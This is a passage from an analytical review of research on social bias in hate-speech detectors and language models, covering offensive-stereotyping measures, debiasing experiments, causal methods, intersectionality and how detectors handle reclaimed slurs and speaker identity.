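Her plan had three steps. The first was to build a dataset for measuring intersectional bias, covering race and gender together. The second was to run hate-speech datasets through a biased model and a debiased version of it, and to calculate the average change in the predictions. Statisticians call this an average treatment effect, and here the "treatment" is the bias. The third step was to measure the harm as a gap in false positive rates:

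unfairness = false positive rate for the marginalised group − false positive rate for the non-marginalised group

Elsafoury planned to use the pretrained models without fine-tuning them, so that bias in the hate-speech data would not affect the result. This would only partly have worked, because a pretrained model can't classify posts as hate speech by itself, and any classifier added on top would have to learn from labelled posts. The comparison also assumes that debiasing removes the bias and changes nothing else.

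Elsafoury did not carry out the causal analysis or build the intersectional dataset for her doctorate. Her thesis, *Darkness Cannot Drive Out Darkness* (2023), lists both as future work. It relies mainly on correlations between bias scores and detectors' results, along with some experiments in removing bias.

In one part of the thesis, Elsafoury compared word vectors learned from different sources. Vectors from Twitter, Urban Dictionary and the forums 4chan and 8chan led to better detection than vectors from Wikipedia and Google News. Elsafoury found no strong evidence that the social-media vectors were more socially biased. They may have improved detection because they contain more information about insults, rather than because of prejudice.

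### What the bias scores measure

The thesis used several published measures of bias in language models. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. Its score is the share of pairs in which a model gives the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 0.5 means no preference. StereoSet also compares stereotyped sentences with others. SEAT measures how close a model's internal representations of sentences about a group are to those of sentences about certain attributes.

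Elsafoury also introduced a measure of "systematic offensive stereotyping" (SOS), the tendency to associate marginalised groups with profanity. To measure it in word vectors, she averaged the vectors of 427 swear words and calculated how similar each identity word, such as "lesbian" or "man", was to that average. All fifteen sets of vectors she examined showed the association, and it was significantly stronger for marginalised groups.

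Language models need a different test, because their representation of a word depends on the sentence around it. Elsafoury (2023), in *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models*, combined 78 identity words with 21 pairs of profane and pleasant words to make 1,638 sentence pairs, such as "You are a dumb Asian" and "You are a friendly Asian". The SOS score is the share of pairs in which the words common to both sentences are more probable alongside the profane word:

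SOS = number of pairs where score(profane) > score(pleasant) / number of pairs

She tested the models BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. BERT scored 0.58 for marginalised racial groups and 0.50 for non-marginalised ones. For sexual orientation, it scored 0.58 for marginalised groups and 0.71 for non-marginalised ones. None of the differences between marginalised and non-marginalised groups was statistically significant.

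The reversal may be an artefact of the word list. Only two words, "cisgender" and "heterosexual", represent the non-marginalised side of sexual orientation, and the published list misspells the second. Each appears in 21 word pairs, which gives 42 sentence pairs, so the 0.71 represents 30 of the 42.

### Too few models and conflicting measures

Elsafoury then asked whether models with higher SOS scores were better or worse at detecting hate speech. She fine-tuned the three models on six datasets and correlated their F1 scores with their SOS scores for six kinds of identity. Some of the 36 correlations were strongly positive and others strongly negative, and she called the result inconclusive.

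With only three models, a correlation has to be stronger than 0.997 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so it was almost inevitable that most would not be. Two of the 36 correlations are significant, which is about what chance would produce. Both are −0.999 and come from a dataset of aggressive Wikipedia comments, on which the best and worst models' F1 scores differ by only 0.005. They are also almost the same finding, since one uses the SOS scores for gender and the other uses those for religion, and these scores rise and fall together across the three models.

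F1 is also the wrong measure for much of this question. If annotators and a pretrained model share a prejudice, the model's prejudice may help it predict the annotators' labels, and so raise F1 while harming speakers who said nothing hateful.

Fairness is a more relevant outcome, and Elsafoury reports that bias does affect it. The CrowS-Pairs scores correlated positively with all three of her measures of unfairness, and the SOS scores with two of them. But she acknowledges that these correlations weren't significant either, so her conclusion is too strong.

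Her tables contain nine pairs of scores that allow a rough check, one for each of the three models on gender, race and religion. The correlation between CrowS-Pairs bias and the gap in false positive rates is about 0.65, just short of statistical significance. Without RoBERTa's pair for religion, it falls to about 0.16.

The measures also contradict one another. RoBERTa is the most biased of the three models on religion according to CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but by far the least biased according to SEAT. SEAT scores correlated negatively with unfairness, meaning that models with higher SEAT bias scores tended to be fairer detectors. At least one of these measures must miss the bias that matters to a detector, and perhaps all of them do.

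Even a strong correlation would not show that bias causes the errors, because the three models also differ in size, training text and training method, any of which could affect their errors. In *Thesis Distillation*, a summary of her doctorate, Elsafoury (2023) notes that the correlations are mostly insignificant and suggests that causal methods could be more effective. The null results are therefore no reason to think that stereotypes in pretrained models are harmless.

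### Removing bias from the model or the data

A better test is to reduce one model's bias and see whether its errors change. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) did this with the same three models in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*. They present the work as a comparison of debiasing methods, but it is closer than the correlations to the causal test Elsafoury had planned.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on part of a collection of about 400,000 online comments, labelled for toxicity and for the identity of the target. For testing, they took comments about one group and made copies about other groups, so that every group appeared in the same contexts. "Fairness" here means treating comments *about* different groups equally, and the speakers' identities are unknown.

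The researchers tried several interventions. In one, they estimated the direction in which a model's representations of, say, sentences about men and women differ, and removed it either before or after fine-tuning. In another, they swapped identity words in the training comments, so that a comment about Muslims also appeared in versions about Christians and Jews. In a third, they generated extra toxic comments until the proportion of toxic comments was similar across groups.

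BERT's results on religion are typical in most respects. The gaps, in percentage points, are between comments about Christians and comments about Muslims and Jews. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Intervention on BERT | AUC | False positive gap | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.830 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Remove bias before fine-tuning | 0.833 | 1.5 | 8.4 |
| Remove bias after fine-tuning | 0.447 | 0 | 0 |
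| Swap identities in training data | 0.837 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Add toxic comments | 0.817 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Swap identities and add toxic comments | 0.810 | 0 | 0.1 |

Removing bias after fine-tuning closed the gaps between groups, but only because the detector could no longer recognise toxicity and so treated every group the same. Swapping identities worked much better. It slightly raised the AUC of all three models and reduced most of the gaps, though not for race in RoBERTa, where the false positive gap grew from 0.3 to 1.8 points.

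Of the interventions, removing bias before fine-tuning most directly tests whether the pretrained model's stereotypes cause unfairness. It mostly failed to improve fairness, perhaps because the stereotypes matter little, because fine-tuning taught them to the model again, or because the procedure never removed them.

There is some evidence for the third. In her SOS paper, Elsafoury used the same technique to remove the direction associated with profanity. Some bias scores fell, but BERT's SOS score for gender rose from 0.49 to 0.78, and ALBERT's CrowS-Pairs score for race rose from 0.51 to 0.74. The SEAT scores did not change. If the technique doesn't reliably reduce bias, we can learn little about the effects of bias from finding that fairness stayed the same after using it.

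The success of swapping suggests that the training data are an important cause of unequal treatment, but the test favours this method. Elsafoury and colleagues made the test comments by the same kind of swapping, so the test comments resembled the swapped comments used in training. Elsafoury acknowledges this in her thesis.

The researchers also argue that imbalance in the number of comments about each group matters more than imbalance in the proportion that are toxic. Their correlations can't support this, because both imbalances were largest for religion, then race, then gender. With only three kinds of identity to compare, the effects of the two imbalances are almost impossible to separate.

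Swapping also assumes that a comment deserves the same label whichever group it mentions. That is reasonable for "Muslims live next door", but not for an attack if the definition of hate speech excludes attacks on dominant groups. The assumption would be worse if the speaker's identity were swapped. If a developer copied a friendly use of a reclaimed slur, changed the stated author to someone outside the group and kept the "harmless" label, the detector would learn to ignore a difference that most annotators think matters.

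Swapping also doesn't correct the original labels. Maronikolakis and colleagues had this problem when they balanced their data and the gap for AAE did not narrow. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, found that relabelling the data was more effective than debiasing a model trained on biased data. Their relabelling weakened the association between AAE and toxicity even though the new labels were synthetic. This is good evidence that labels are one cause of the association, but it doesn't establish that the new labels were right.

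### Subtracting a word's direct effect

Relabelling is expensive, so some researchers leave the labels alone and change how the detector uses them. In *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the effect a suspicious word has by itself while keeping its effect in context. A detector that ignored swear words entirely would lose accuracy, because they are often a clue to abuse.

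Their detector has three branches. One reads the whole sentence (x), one reads only the words in it that appear on a list of slurs, swear words and group names (b), and one reads a combination of the two (e). After training, the detector scores each post twice. The first score uses all three branches. For the second, the detector replaces the outputs of the sentence and combination branches with fixed values, marked with asterisks, so that only the listed words can affect the result. The calculation is

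total effect (TE) = Y(e, x, b) − Y(e\*, x\*, b\*)

natural direct effect (NDE) = Y(e\*, x\*, b) − Y(e\*, x\*, b\*)

total indirect effect (TIE) = TE − NDE = Y(e, x, b) − Y(e\*, x\*, b)

Y is the detector's score, and the TIE is the final prediction. Suppose a swear word by itself scores 1.8, a friendly message containing it scores 1.9, and a threat containing it scores 3.0. Subtracting the word's own score leaves 0.1 for the friendly message and 1.2 for the threat, so the friendly message no longer scores high just because it contains the word.

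Lu and colleagues tested the method on the 2018 Twitter dataset. For the basic version of RoBERTa, it cut the false positive rate on tweets with inoffensive group names, such as "gay", from 8.4% to 2.9%. Overall F1 stayed almost the same, at 91.9% compared with 91.7%. On a separate set of sentences that people wrote to fool detectors, F1 rose from 82% to 86%. An earlier method that also used a words-only branch, but discarded it after training, reduced accuracy by about 2.5 points on average.

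The method helped much less with tweets containing offensive words for minorities, where the false positive rate fell only from 81% to 71%. Even this drop may be noise, because the test set seems to have had only 14 harmless tweets of this kind, so the drop amounts to between one and two fewer tweets wrongly flagged. The figure of 14 is inferred from the published rates for these tweets, nearly all of which are averages of multiples of one fourteenth.

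Annotators labelled 541 of the dataset's 558 tweets with the -a form of the n-word toxic, which leaves few non-toxic examples. Some of those 541 may be friendly uses that annotators misread. The subtraction can weaken the word's effect on the prediction, but it doesn't change the annotators' effect on the label. Lu and colleagues also say they did not investigate dialect. Since their detector has no information about the speaker, it must give an insider and an outsider the same score for the same words.

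The "direct effect" here is a quantity inside the detector, not the effect of a word on a human reader. It depends on a researcher's word list and on the values chosen to stand in for a missing sentence.

### Modelling the writer's motive

Zhao, Patwa and colleagues base their detector, CADET, on a causal graph of how people come to write hateful posts (*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, 2026). They assume that a writer's motivation, target and style jointly produce the post, and that the platform and its social setting influence all three. For instance, a strict moderator may lead a racist to replace slurs with hints. They also assume that the label depends on the setting and the writer's genuine motivation.

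CADET uses RoBERTa to convert a post into numbers, then divides them into components meant to represent motivation, target, style and setting. Further training penalises overlap between the components. CADET uses only the motivation component to decide whether the post is hate speech. It also switches the style component between explicit and implicit, on the principle that a hateful post is still hateful when its author avoids slurs. When trained on one style and tested on the other, CADET achieved an average F1 of 0.81, a relative improvement of 13% over the best earlier method.

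This could in principle help with reclaimed slurs, which combine an explicit style with a friendly motive. But the graph includes neither the speaker's identity nor the annotator. It treats the label as a consequence of what the writer meant, although annotators assign labels based on what they think the writer meant. Nobody measured the writers' motives, so the motivation component consists of whatever helps predict the labels once training has discouraged overlap with the other components. If annotators mistook AAE for hostility, CADET could learn to treat the dialect as a sign of a hateful motive.

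Zhao and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that a causal graph can help a detector handle a change of style. Their graph doesn't include speakers, so it can't show whether using it makes the detector fairer to them.

### When two identities matter together

Bias against a group defined by two identities may differ from the sum of the biases against each. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989 to describe how Black women's experience differs from both white women's and Black men's. Elsafoury argued in her proposal that common measures of gender bias do not capture this difference. They test whether a model associates women with words such as "nurturing" and "sensitive", which reflect ideas of femininity among white Americans more than among Black Americans. Adding a race score to such a gender score would not correct this flaw.

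Causal intersectionality makes the idea measurable. For example, a researcher might show a detector the same harmless posts with four different descriptions of the speaker and get these false positive rates.

| Stated speaker | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Neither lesbian nor Muslim | 5% |
| Muslim | 10% |
| Lesbian | 12% |
| Lesbian Muslim | 30% |

Being described as Muslim adds 5 points and being described as lesbian adds 7. If the two effects simply added up, the rate for lesbian Muslims would be 17%. The actual rate is 13 points higher, and this is the intersectional effect:

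30 − 10 − 12 + 5 = 13

Checking each identity separately would miss most of the harm. However, whether the combined effect is larger than expected can depend on whether the separate effects are added or multiplied. "Muslim" doubles the error rate from 5% to 10%, and "lesbian" multiplies it by 2.4, to 12%. Adding the two increases to the baseline gives an expected rate of 17%, while multiplying the effects gives 24%. An actual rate of 20% would be higher than the first prediction but lower than the second, so researchers have to say which comparison they mean.

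Miyanishi and Nguyen (2024), in *Causal Intersectionality and Dual Form of Gradient Descent for Multimodal Analysis*, applied the concept to hateful memes, but with an image and a caption in place of two social identities. "Love the way you smell today" is harmless beside a rose, and a picture of a skunk is harmless with a plain description. Together, the caption and the skunk make an insult. The researchers took 162 hateful memes and compared each with harmless versions in which either the image or the text was different. Their measure is

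miATE = score for the hateful meme − sum of the scores for the harmless versions

This formula leaves out the baseline, the "+ 5" in the example above. The omission matters little if a detector scores harmless material near zero, but it would make the formula misleading for false positive rates. For lesbian Muslims, the formula would give 30 − 10 − 12 = 8 points instead of 13. If the two effects only added up, the combined rate would be 17, and the formula would give 17 − 10 − 12 = −5, a negative intersectional effect where there is none.

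In the meme study, one of the three detectors, VisualBERT, attended more to text than to images. When Miyanishi and Nguyen replaced part of it with a component pretrained only on text, it attended to text even more. What a model learns before fine-tuning can therefore change how it later detects hate. But greater attention to text is not a social bias, and the study did not examine race, gender or religion.

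Evidence about real intersectional groups is still mostly correlational. For example, Kim and colleagues' finding about tweets that resemble Black men's speech comes from comparing different tweets by people whose race and gender were guessed. A causal test would keep each tweet fixed and vary the stated race and gender of its author, as in the table above.

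## Which speaker detectors assume, and what changes when they are told

Annotators can label the same post twice, imagining a different author each time. A detector that sees only the text gives the post one score. Comparing that score with both labels shows which one it matches better.

### Perspective's scores and the missing speaker

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* makes this comparison for Perspective on 300 posts containing the f-word, the b-word or the n-word. For each post, the researchers took the share of annotators who would want it reported if the author were in-group, and the share who would want it reported if the author were out-group. They then measured how far Perspective's "identity attack" score was from each share, and averaged the distances:

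average distance = (1/n) × Σ |share who would report post i − Perspective's score for post i|

Suppose two of six annotators (0.33) would report a post if an insider wrote it, five of six (0.83) would report the same post if an outsider wrote it, and Perspective scores it at 0.70. The score is 0.37 away from the insider proportion and 0.13 away from the outsider proportion, so it is closer to how the annotators would judge the post from an outsider.

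| Average distance from annotators | Out-group author | In-group author |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| f-word | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| b-word | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| All three | 0.22 | 0.30 |

For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores were three times as far from the in-group judgements as from the out-group ones. Perspective scored every such post at 0.40 or higher, although the researchers had chosen some that Detoxify rated highly toxic and some that it rated non-toxic. A Black user who greets a friend with the word would therefore get a fairly high score whatever else the post contained.

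The researchers conclude that Perspective is better calibrated to out-group authors in general, but the overall gap comes entirely from the n-word. For the other two slurs, the average distance between Perspective's scores and annotators' judgements is about 0.25 for in-group authors and 0.26 for out-group authors. Perspective's scores for the b-word are closer to the judgements for in-group authors, perhaps because the word is so often used casually that the training data included many harmless examples. For the f-word, its scores are equally far from both sets of judgements and have the weakest correlation with them.

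Even the small distance of 0.14 for the n-word shows only that Perspective's scores were about as high on average as an outsider's posts would deserve, not that Perspective could pick out the posts annotators would object to. Annotators would report 54% of these posts if an outsider wrote them, but they agreed no better than chance about which ones. By a rough calculation, a detector that gave every n-word post a score of 0.54 would be about 0.15 away from their judgements on average, almost as close as Perspective.

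The measure also treats Perspective's score as the share of people who would report a post, which Hartmann and colleagues warn against. Annotators were asked about reporting hate speech, but the score is for identity attacks. These problems probably don't explain the n-word result, since both apply equally to the in-group and out-group comparisons.

The posts with the largest distances suggest what Perspective missed. Some repeated a slur or combined several, which raised the score even when the writer was quoting someone else's abuse. One used the f-slur to mean a cigarette. Another paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname, and Perspective gave it a high score because it contained the n-word.

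### Naming the author in the prompt

Dorn and colleagues tested five detectors on QueerReclaimLex, a dataset whose items gender-queer annotators had labelled for harm, for both in-group and out-group authors. Two of the detectors, Perspective and Detoxify, receive only the text. Their results suggest that they don't treat every author as out-group. Annotators thought most of the items would be harmful from an out-group author, but Detoxify flagged only 47% of those and Perspective about 28%. Most of the flags from both detectors would be wrong if the author were in-group.

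The other three detectors were language models: GPT-3.5 (2022), Llama 2 13B (2023) and Mistral 7B (2023). Language models can take instructions, so Dorn and colleagues could vary what each one knew about the author. They used three prompts:

- The plain prompt gave the definition of harm that the annotators had used, explained "in-group" and "out-group", and asked for a score from 0 to 1. It left out who the author was.
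- The identity prompt added a sentence such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post."
- The third prompt also gave four worked examples, each with an author, a post, a score and an explanation. In one, a trans person describes a customer who refused to pay because of who was serving her. The explanation is that recalling an insult aimed at oneself is harmless.

The table gives the F1 scores.

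| Model | In-group, plain | In-group, identity | In-group, examples | Out-group, plain | Out-group, identity | Out-group, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Mistral | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

With the plain prompt, all three models had higher F1 scores against the out-group labels. Dorn and colleagues infer that the models implicitly treated every author as an out-group member. But F1 is weak evidence for this because it depends heavily on how many items are labeled harmful. The published rates are 15.5% for in-group authors and 82.4% for out-group authors, so a program that flagged every item would score about 0.27 and 0.90 respectively. (The exact values depend on how the researchers counted "uncertain" answers.) A large gap in F1 would therefore appear whichever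 kind of author the models assumed.

The identity prompt is a better test of whether a model already treats every author as an outsider. Telling the model that the author was an outsider raised recall from 64% to 80% for GPT-3.5 and from 54% to 80% for Llama 2. These two models had therefore not been treating the authors fully as outsiders, since the prompt should then have changed very little. Mistral's recall fell from 32% to 20%, which is hard to explain whether or not it already assumed an outsider.

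Saying that the author was an insider should have helped a great deal, because nine of the eleven kinds of harm in the definition apply only to outsiders. But Llama 2's precision and recall hardly moved. It became stricter with outsiders and no more lenient with insiders, as if any mention of group membership were a reason for suspicion at worst and irrelevant at best. GPT-3.5 improved somewhat. (The paper's conclusion mentions an average fall in F1 of 19.8% when the models were given the in-group identity, but its table shows no such fall.)

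This was partly a failure to follow instructions. Even without any knowledge of queer culture, a model could determine that most of the definition no longer applied by combining a rule in one part of the prompt with a fact in another. Models of that generation often did this badly.

The worked examples helped much more. The published precision and recall imply that the examples cut the number of wrongly flagged posts by in-group authors by more than half for GPT-3.5 and by about 70% for Llama 2 and Mistral. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 kept most of their recall, but Mistral's fell from 65% to 28%, so its reduction came mainly from flagging fewer posts overall. With examples, GPT-3.5 also missed more of the harmful posts by outsiders, catching 53% of them compared with 80% when the prompt gave only the author's identity.

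Dorn and colleagues also measured how much each model relied on the slur itself, using regression to predict the harm scores only from which of the eight words filled the gap. The choice of word explained at least 19% of the variation in every model's scores under the plain prompt, but no more than 5% in the annotators' labels. The f-word and two slurs for trans people got the highest scores. The word mattered less when the prompt included the author's identity, and less still with examples.

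### When the post itself reveals the speaker

A platform may have no information about an author beyond the post, but some posts make the author's identity fairly clear. Dorn and colleagues report that all five detectors did even worse on the 464 items whose wording implied an in-group author, with F1 never above 0.24 under any prompt. The researchers conclude that the models failed to use the clue.

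That conclusion is too strong. Every recall figure for these items is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that only 15 of the 464 were harmful. With so few, even a good detector would get a low F1. One that caught 12 of the 15 and wrongly flagged only 10% of the harmless items would have an F1 of about 0.33.

False positives are more informative here. Assuming 15 items were harmful, Llama 2 wrongly flagged about 47% of the harmless ones under the plain prompt, and GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged more than half. These results are very poor for posts whose writers had practically identified themselves. When the prompt included worked examples, Llama 2's rate fell to about 15%. Its F1 rose only from 0.11 to 0.23, which hides an improvement that queer users would notice.

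### A stated identity compared with a dialect

Most posts contain no slur, and a detector should usually judge these the same way whoever is speaking. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three large language models and one smaller one do so. It altered each sentence in two ways, either stating the speaker's identity or leaving it unstated and putting the sentence into a dialect associated with it, and counted how often the verdict flipped between "hateful" and "not hateful". Dialect caused more flips than a stated identity, the rate varied between identities, and larger models changed their verdicts less often.

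An earlier version of the paper, by Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), reached the same conclusions with four large language models and shows the size of the effect. It used 3,000 sentences from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, 600 of them hateful. The researchers stated the speaker's identity by putting the sentence in quotation marks after a phrase such as "The Indian person said". The five identities were African American, British, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean. The table shows the lowest and highest flip rates among them.

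| Model | Identity stated | Rewritten in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 12.4% to 24.0% | 12.1% to 15.3% |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 3.0% to 3.7% | 8.9% to 12.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 9.5% to 13.3% | 20.0% to 23.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo (2023) | 1.8% to 2.3% | 7.7% to 10.7% |

Stating the speaker's identity had almost no effect on GPT-4-turbo's verdicts. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, changed its verdict for 24% of sentences when the speaker was described as African American, compared with about 13% when the speaker was described as British.

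Even those flips may not all be reactions to ethnicity. Adding "The British person said" also turns a remark into a report of a remark, which a reader may judge more leniently. A version beginning "The person said" would have shown how many flips the wording alone causes. The researchers report that the sentences that flipped overlapped more across identities when the identity was stated than when it was expressed in dialect. One would expect this if some verdicts were borderline and any change could tip them.

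The dialect results have a more serious problem, because a language model, Llama 3 8B, translated every sentence into each dialect, which made 15,000 new texts. If a translation changes what a sentence means, a different verdict on the translation may be correct.

One of the paper's examples shows this. The original sentence expresses a wish to shoot some children. In the "British" version, the speaker is upset about the young and thinks a good bashing would sort them out. Llama 3 8B labeled the first hateful and the second not hateful, and the researchers counted this as a flip, even though the translation had turned a threat to shoot into a complaint about discipline. In another example, a harmless remark about a medical procedure was labeled hateful in its "African American" version. The translation had added a sentence about having no time for mess, and its exaggerated spelling reads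 like mockery of the dialect. A detector might reasonably react to that, and real speakers wouldn't write it.

In 372 cases, Llama 3 8B refused to translate the sentence and returned a message saying that it could not generate offensive content. Any detector should call that message harmless, so the verdict would flip if the original was hateful. If all 372 refusals replaced hateful sentences and stayed in the test, they would account for about 2.5 percentage points of GPT-4-turbo's average flip rate of 9.6%. The remaining 7% or so is still well above the 2% flip rate for a stated identity.

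Malik and colleagues, who speak the dialects, checked a random sample and thought the rewrites kept the meaning, but the examples they chose to print give reason to doubt this. A useful control would have the same model rephrase each sentence in standard English. This would show how many flips rewriting causes in general, and only flips beyond that number could be due to dialect.

A flip also doesn't show who is harmed by it. GPT-4-turbo and Llama 3 70B mostly kept their harmless verdicts but more often changed hateful ones to harmless. Bad translations and refusals would produce this pattern. Harmless sentences were more likely to become "hateful" in the African American and Jamaican versions than in the others, which is the result most relevant to false positives. It agrees with the evidence from real tweets in African American English, and with Okpala and Cheng's finding that naming the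 dialect made models harsher. But the caricatured spelling could also have contributed to this result.

### What comes after Perspective

Jigsaw has announced that Perspective's last day will be 31 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the tests described above or score new posts to compare them with old ones. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) call the tool deprecated and ask whether the language models replacing it handle reclaimed slurs any better. They used the 300 posts from *IYKYK*, which both had worked on.

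The study tested four general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama 7B) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard), with Perspective as a baseline. Each system had to classify the slur in a post as reclaimed or derogatory. If a system couldn't do this directly, its output was converted to one of those labels, so an "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard counted as "derogatory".

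The correct labels came from a majority vote of the annotators, who had judged what kind of reclamation each post contained, supposing its author was in-group. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed. Cohen's kappa between the systems and these labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 over all three slurs. It was highest for the b-word. For the n-word it was negative for nearly every system, and the highest value was 0.04, for Llama 3.1.

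Overall, systems built for moderation did no better or worse than general models. ShieldGemma had a higher F1 than Gemma 2, the model it was built from. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than Omni-Moderation, while Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 scored almost the same. Perspective scored near the bottom.

WildGuard performed worst. It flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs, so its F1 for detecting reclamation was zero. Its accuracy of 0.37 implies that it left a few posts unflagged, all of which annotators had labeled derogatory. But the Allen Institute designed WildGuard to check what people ask chatbots to do, and Chance and Chang counted its "harmful request" flag as a judgment that the slur was derogatory. The result is a good reason not to use WildGuard on social media posts, but weaker evidence about the model's ability to interpret them.

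Llama Guard 3's mistakes are harder to justify. Its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people for their personal characteristics, and an affectionate use of a slur between friends does neither. Yet the model flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, and nearly always gave hate as the reason. Since the policy would already have allowed these posts, rewriting it to permit reclamation might not be enough to stop the model from flagging them.

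Because 59% of the posts were reclaimed, a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have an accuracy of 0.59 and an F1 of about 0.74. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation had a higher accuracy, and only with a longer prompt.

### Definitions that lower every score

The longer prompt was meant to steer the models towards the community's judgement. It defined reclaimed and derogatory use, described eight contexts in which a slur may appear, and told the models to assume that the author belonged to the community that had reclaimed the word. The short prompt did none of this.

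The annotators' labels also assumed an in-group author, but the short prompt left this out. Some of the models' poor agreement with the labels may come from assuming a different author. Because the longer prompt changed several things at once, any improvement could be due to the author's identity, the definitions or the description of contexts. Chance and Chang didn't try the longer prompt with an out-group author, so their results can't show whether a model would treat in-group and out-group authors differently.

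The longer prompt raised F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation, and lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. Gemma 2 was the only one for which most changes were corrections on all three slurs. (The Omni-Moderation result is puzzling. Chance and Chang describe a tool that returns scores, but also report written explanations from it and do not make clear how they obtained them.)

ShieldGemma needed a different method because it estimates the probability that a post violates a written policy. Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the average estimated probability of a violation fell for derogatory uses (by 0.06) as well as reclaimed ones (by 0.13).

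Since ShieldGemma's threshold was 0.5, a friendly post that had scored 0.60 would now typically pass, and so would an abusive one that had scored 0.55. Most of the posts were reclaimed and ShieldGemma had been flagging too many of them, so flagging fewer posts of both kinds was bound to raise F1. The new F1 is still below the 0.74 that a system would get by labelling every post as reclaimed.

The drop was larger for reclaimed posts overall, which suggests that ShieldGemma drew some distinction. But for the n-word the drops were nearly equal, at 0.15 for reclaimed uses and 0.13 for derogatory ones, and for the b-word the drop was smaller for reclaimed uses (0.02) than for derogatory ones (0.05). A platform that made this change to protect Black users would also let through more of the abuse aimed at them.

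The longer prompt also changed the models' written explanations. They filled them with words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", and dropped more specific ones such as "affectionately". The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why an n-word post was derogatory. Chance and Chang take this as a sign that the models were reciting the definitions rather than applying them. They may be right, but their method counts words and can't detect negation, and a model that applied the definition properly might also write that a use was "not reclamatory".

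They get some support from *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, a student thesis at Delft University of Technology that gave three small language models different definitions of hate speech, with and without worked examples. The definitions did not reliably improve detection and sometimes made it worse. But those models had only two to three billion parameters, and small models are generally worse at following complicated instructions. Worked examples helped two of the three language models to judge text by in-group authors in QueerReclaimLex, but Chance and Chang's prompts contained none.

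### How well could any detector do?

Chance and Chang conclude that all the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. The low kappas for the n-word are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they partly reflect disagreement among the annotators who labelled the data. When the *IYKYK* researchers merged the two kinds of reclamation into one category, as Chance and Chang did, Krippendorff's alpha between the annotators was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The systems' agreement with the annotators followed the same order.

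If annotators agree no better than chance about which n-word posts are reclaimed, the majority vote on each post depends mostly on which six people happened to answer. No detector could predict that vote from the text, however well it handled Black speech, so we should expect a kappa near zero from a good system as well as a bad one. Chance and Chang acknowledge that the annotators' disagreement weakens any claim that the models fail at an easy task, but this understates the problem for the n-word.

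The evidence about overall leniency is more reliable. When annotators assumed an in-group author, they saw reclamation in 73% of their judgements of n-word posts. A system that labels most of these posts derogatory therefore conflicts with their judgements overall, even if nobody can say which posts it got wrong. The same is true of Perspective's high scores for the n-word.

None of these tests includes a language model released after 2024, unless OpenAI had updated Omni-Moderation, which Chance and Chang ran in its "latest" version. The strongest models of late 2026 follow long instructions far better than GPT-3.5 did, and they may apply a rule that depends on the author's identity without trouble. Tonneau and colleagues' results for GPT-5.1 (2025) are a reason for caution because it flagged many harmless tweets, although it was given only the text. Running a current model on QueerReclaimLex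 with each author identity stated would be cheap, and would show whether this information now makes a difference, as it mostly did not in 2024.

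## Inferring the speaker's identity, and the case for and against using it

A researcher can tell a model that a gay man wrote a post, but a platform would usually have to guess the writer's identity from the post, a username and perhaps a line of biography. A 2026 competition tested how much that line of biography helps.

### Profiles in the MultiPRIDE competition

*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared task at EVALITA, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. Nineteen research teams used the same data to build systems that decide whether a post uses an LGBTQ+ term in a reclaimed way.

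The organisers collected 4,983 posts from 2020 to 2022 in Italian, Spanish and English. They searched for terms related to homosexuality, then narrowed the results with words such as "pride" and "rainbow" to find more reclaimed uses. Five native speakers labelled each post, and the majority vote determined the final label. Teams could compete using the text alone or, in Italian and Spanish, the text and the author's profile biography. The English source had no biographies.

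The organisers' baseline was a BERT-family model fine-tuned separately for each language. The organisers ranked systems by macro F1, the average of the F1 for reclaimed posts and the F1 for all other posts.

| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Labelled reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Baseline, text only | 0.873 | 0.700 | 0.576 |
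| Best system, text only | 0.898 | 0.778 | 0.642 |
| Baseline, text and profile | 0.898 | 0.697 | – |
| Best system, text and profile | 0.902 | 0.738 | – |

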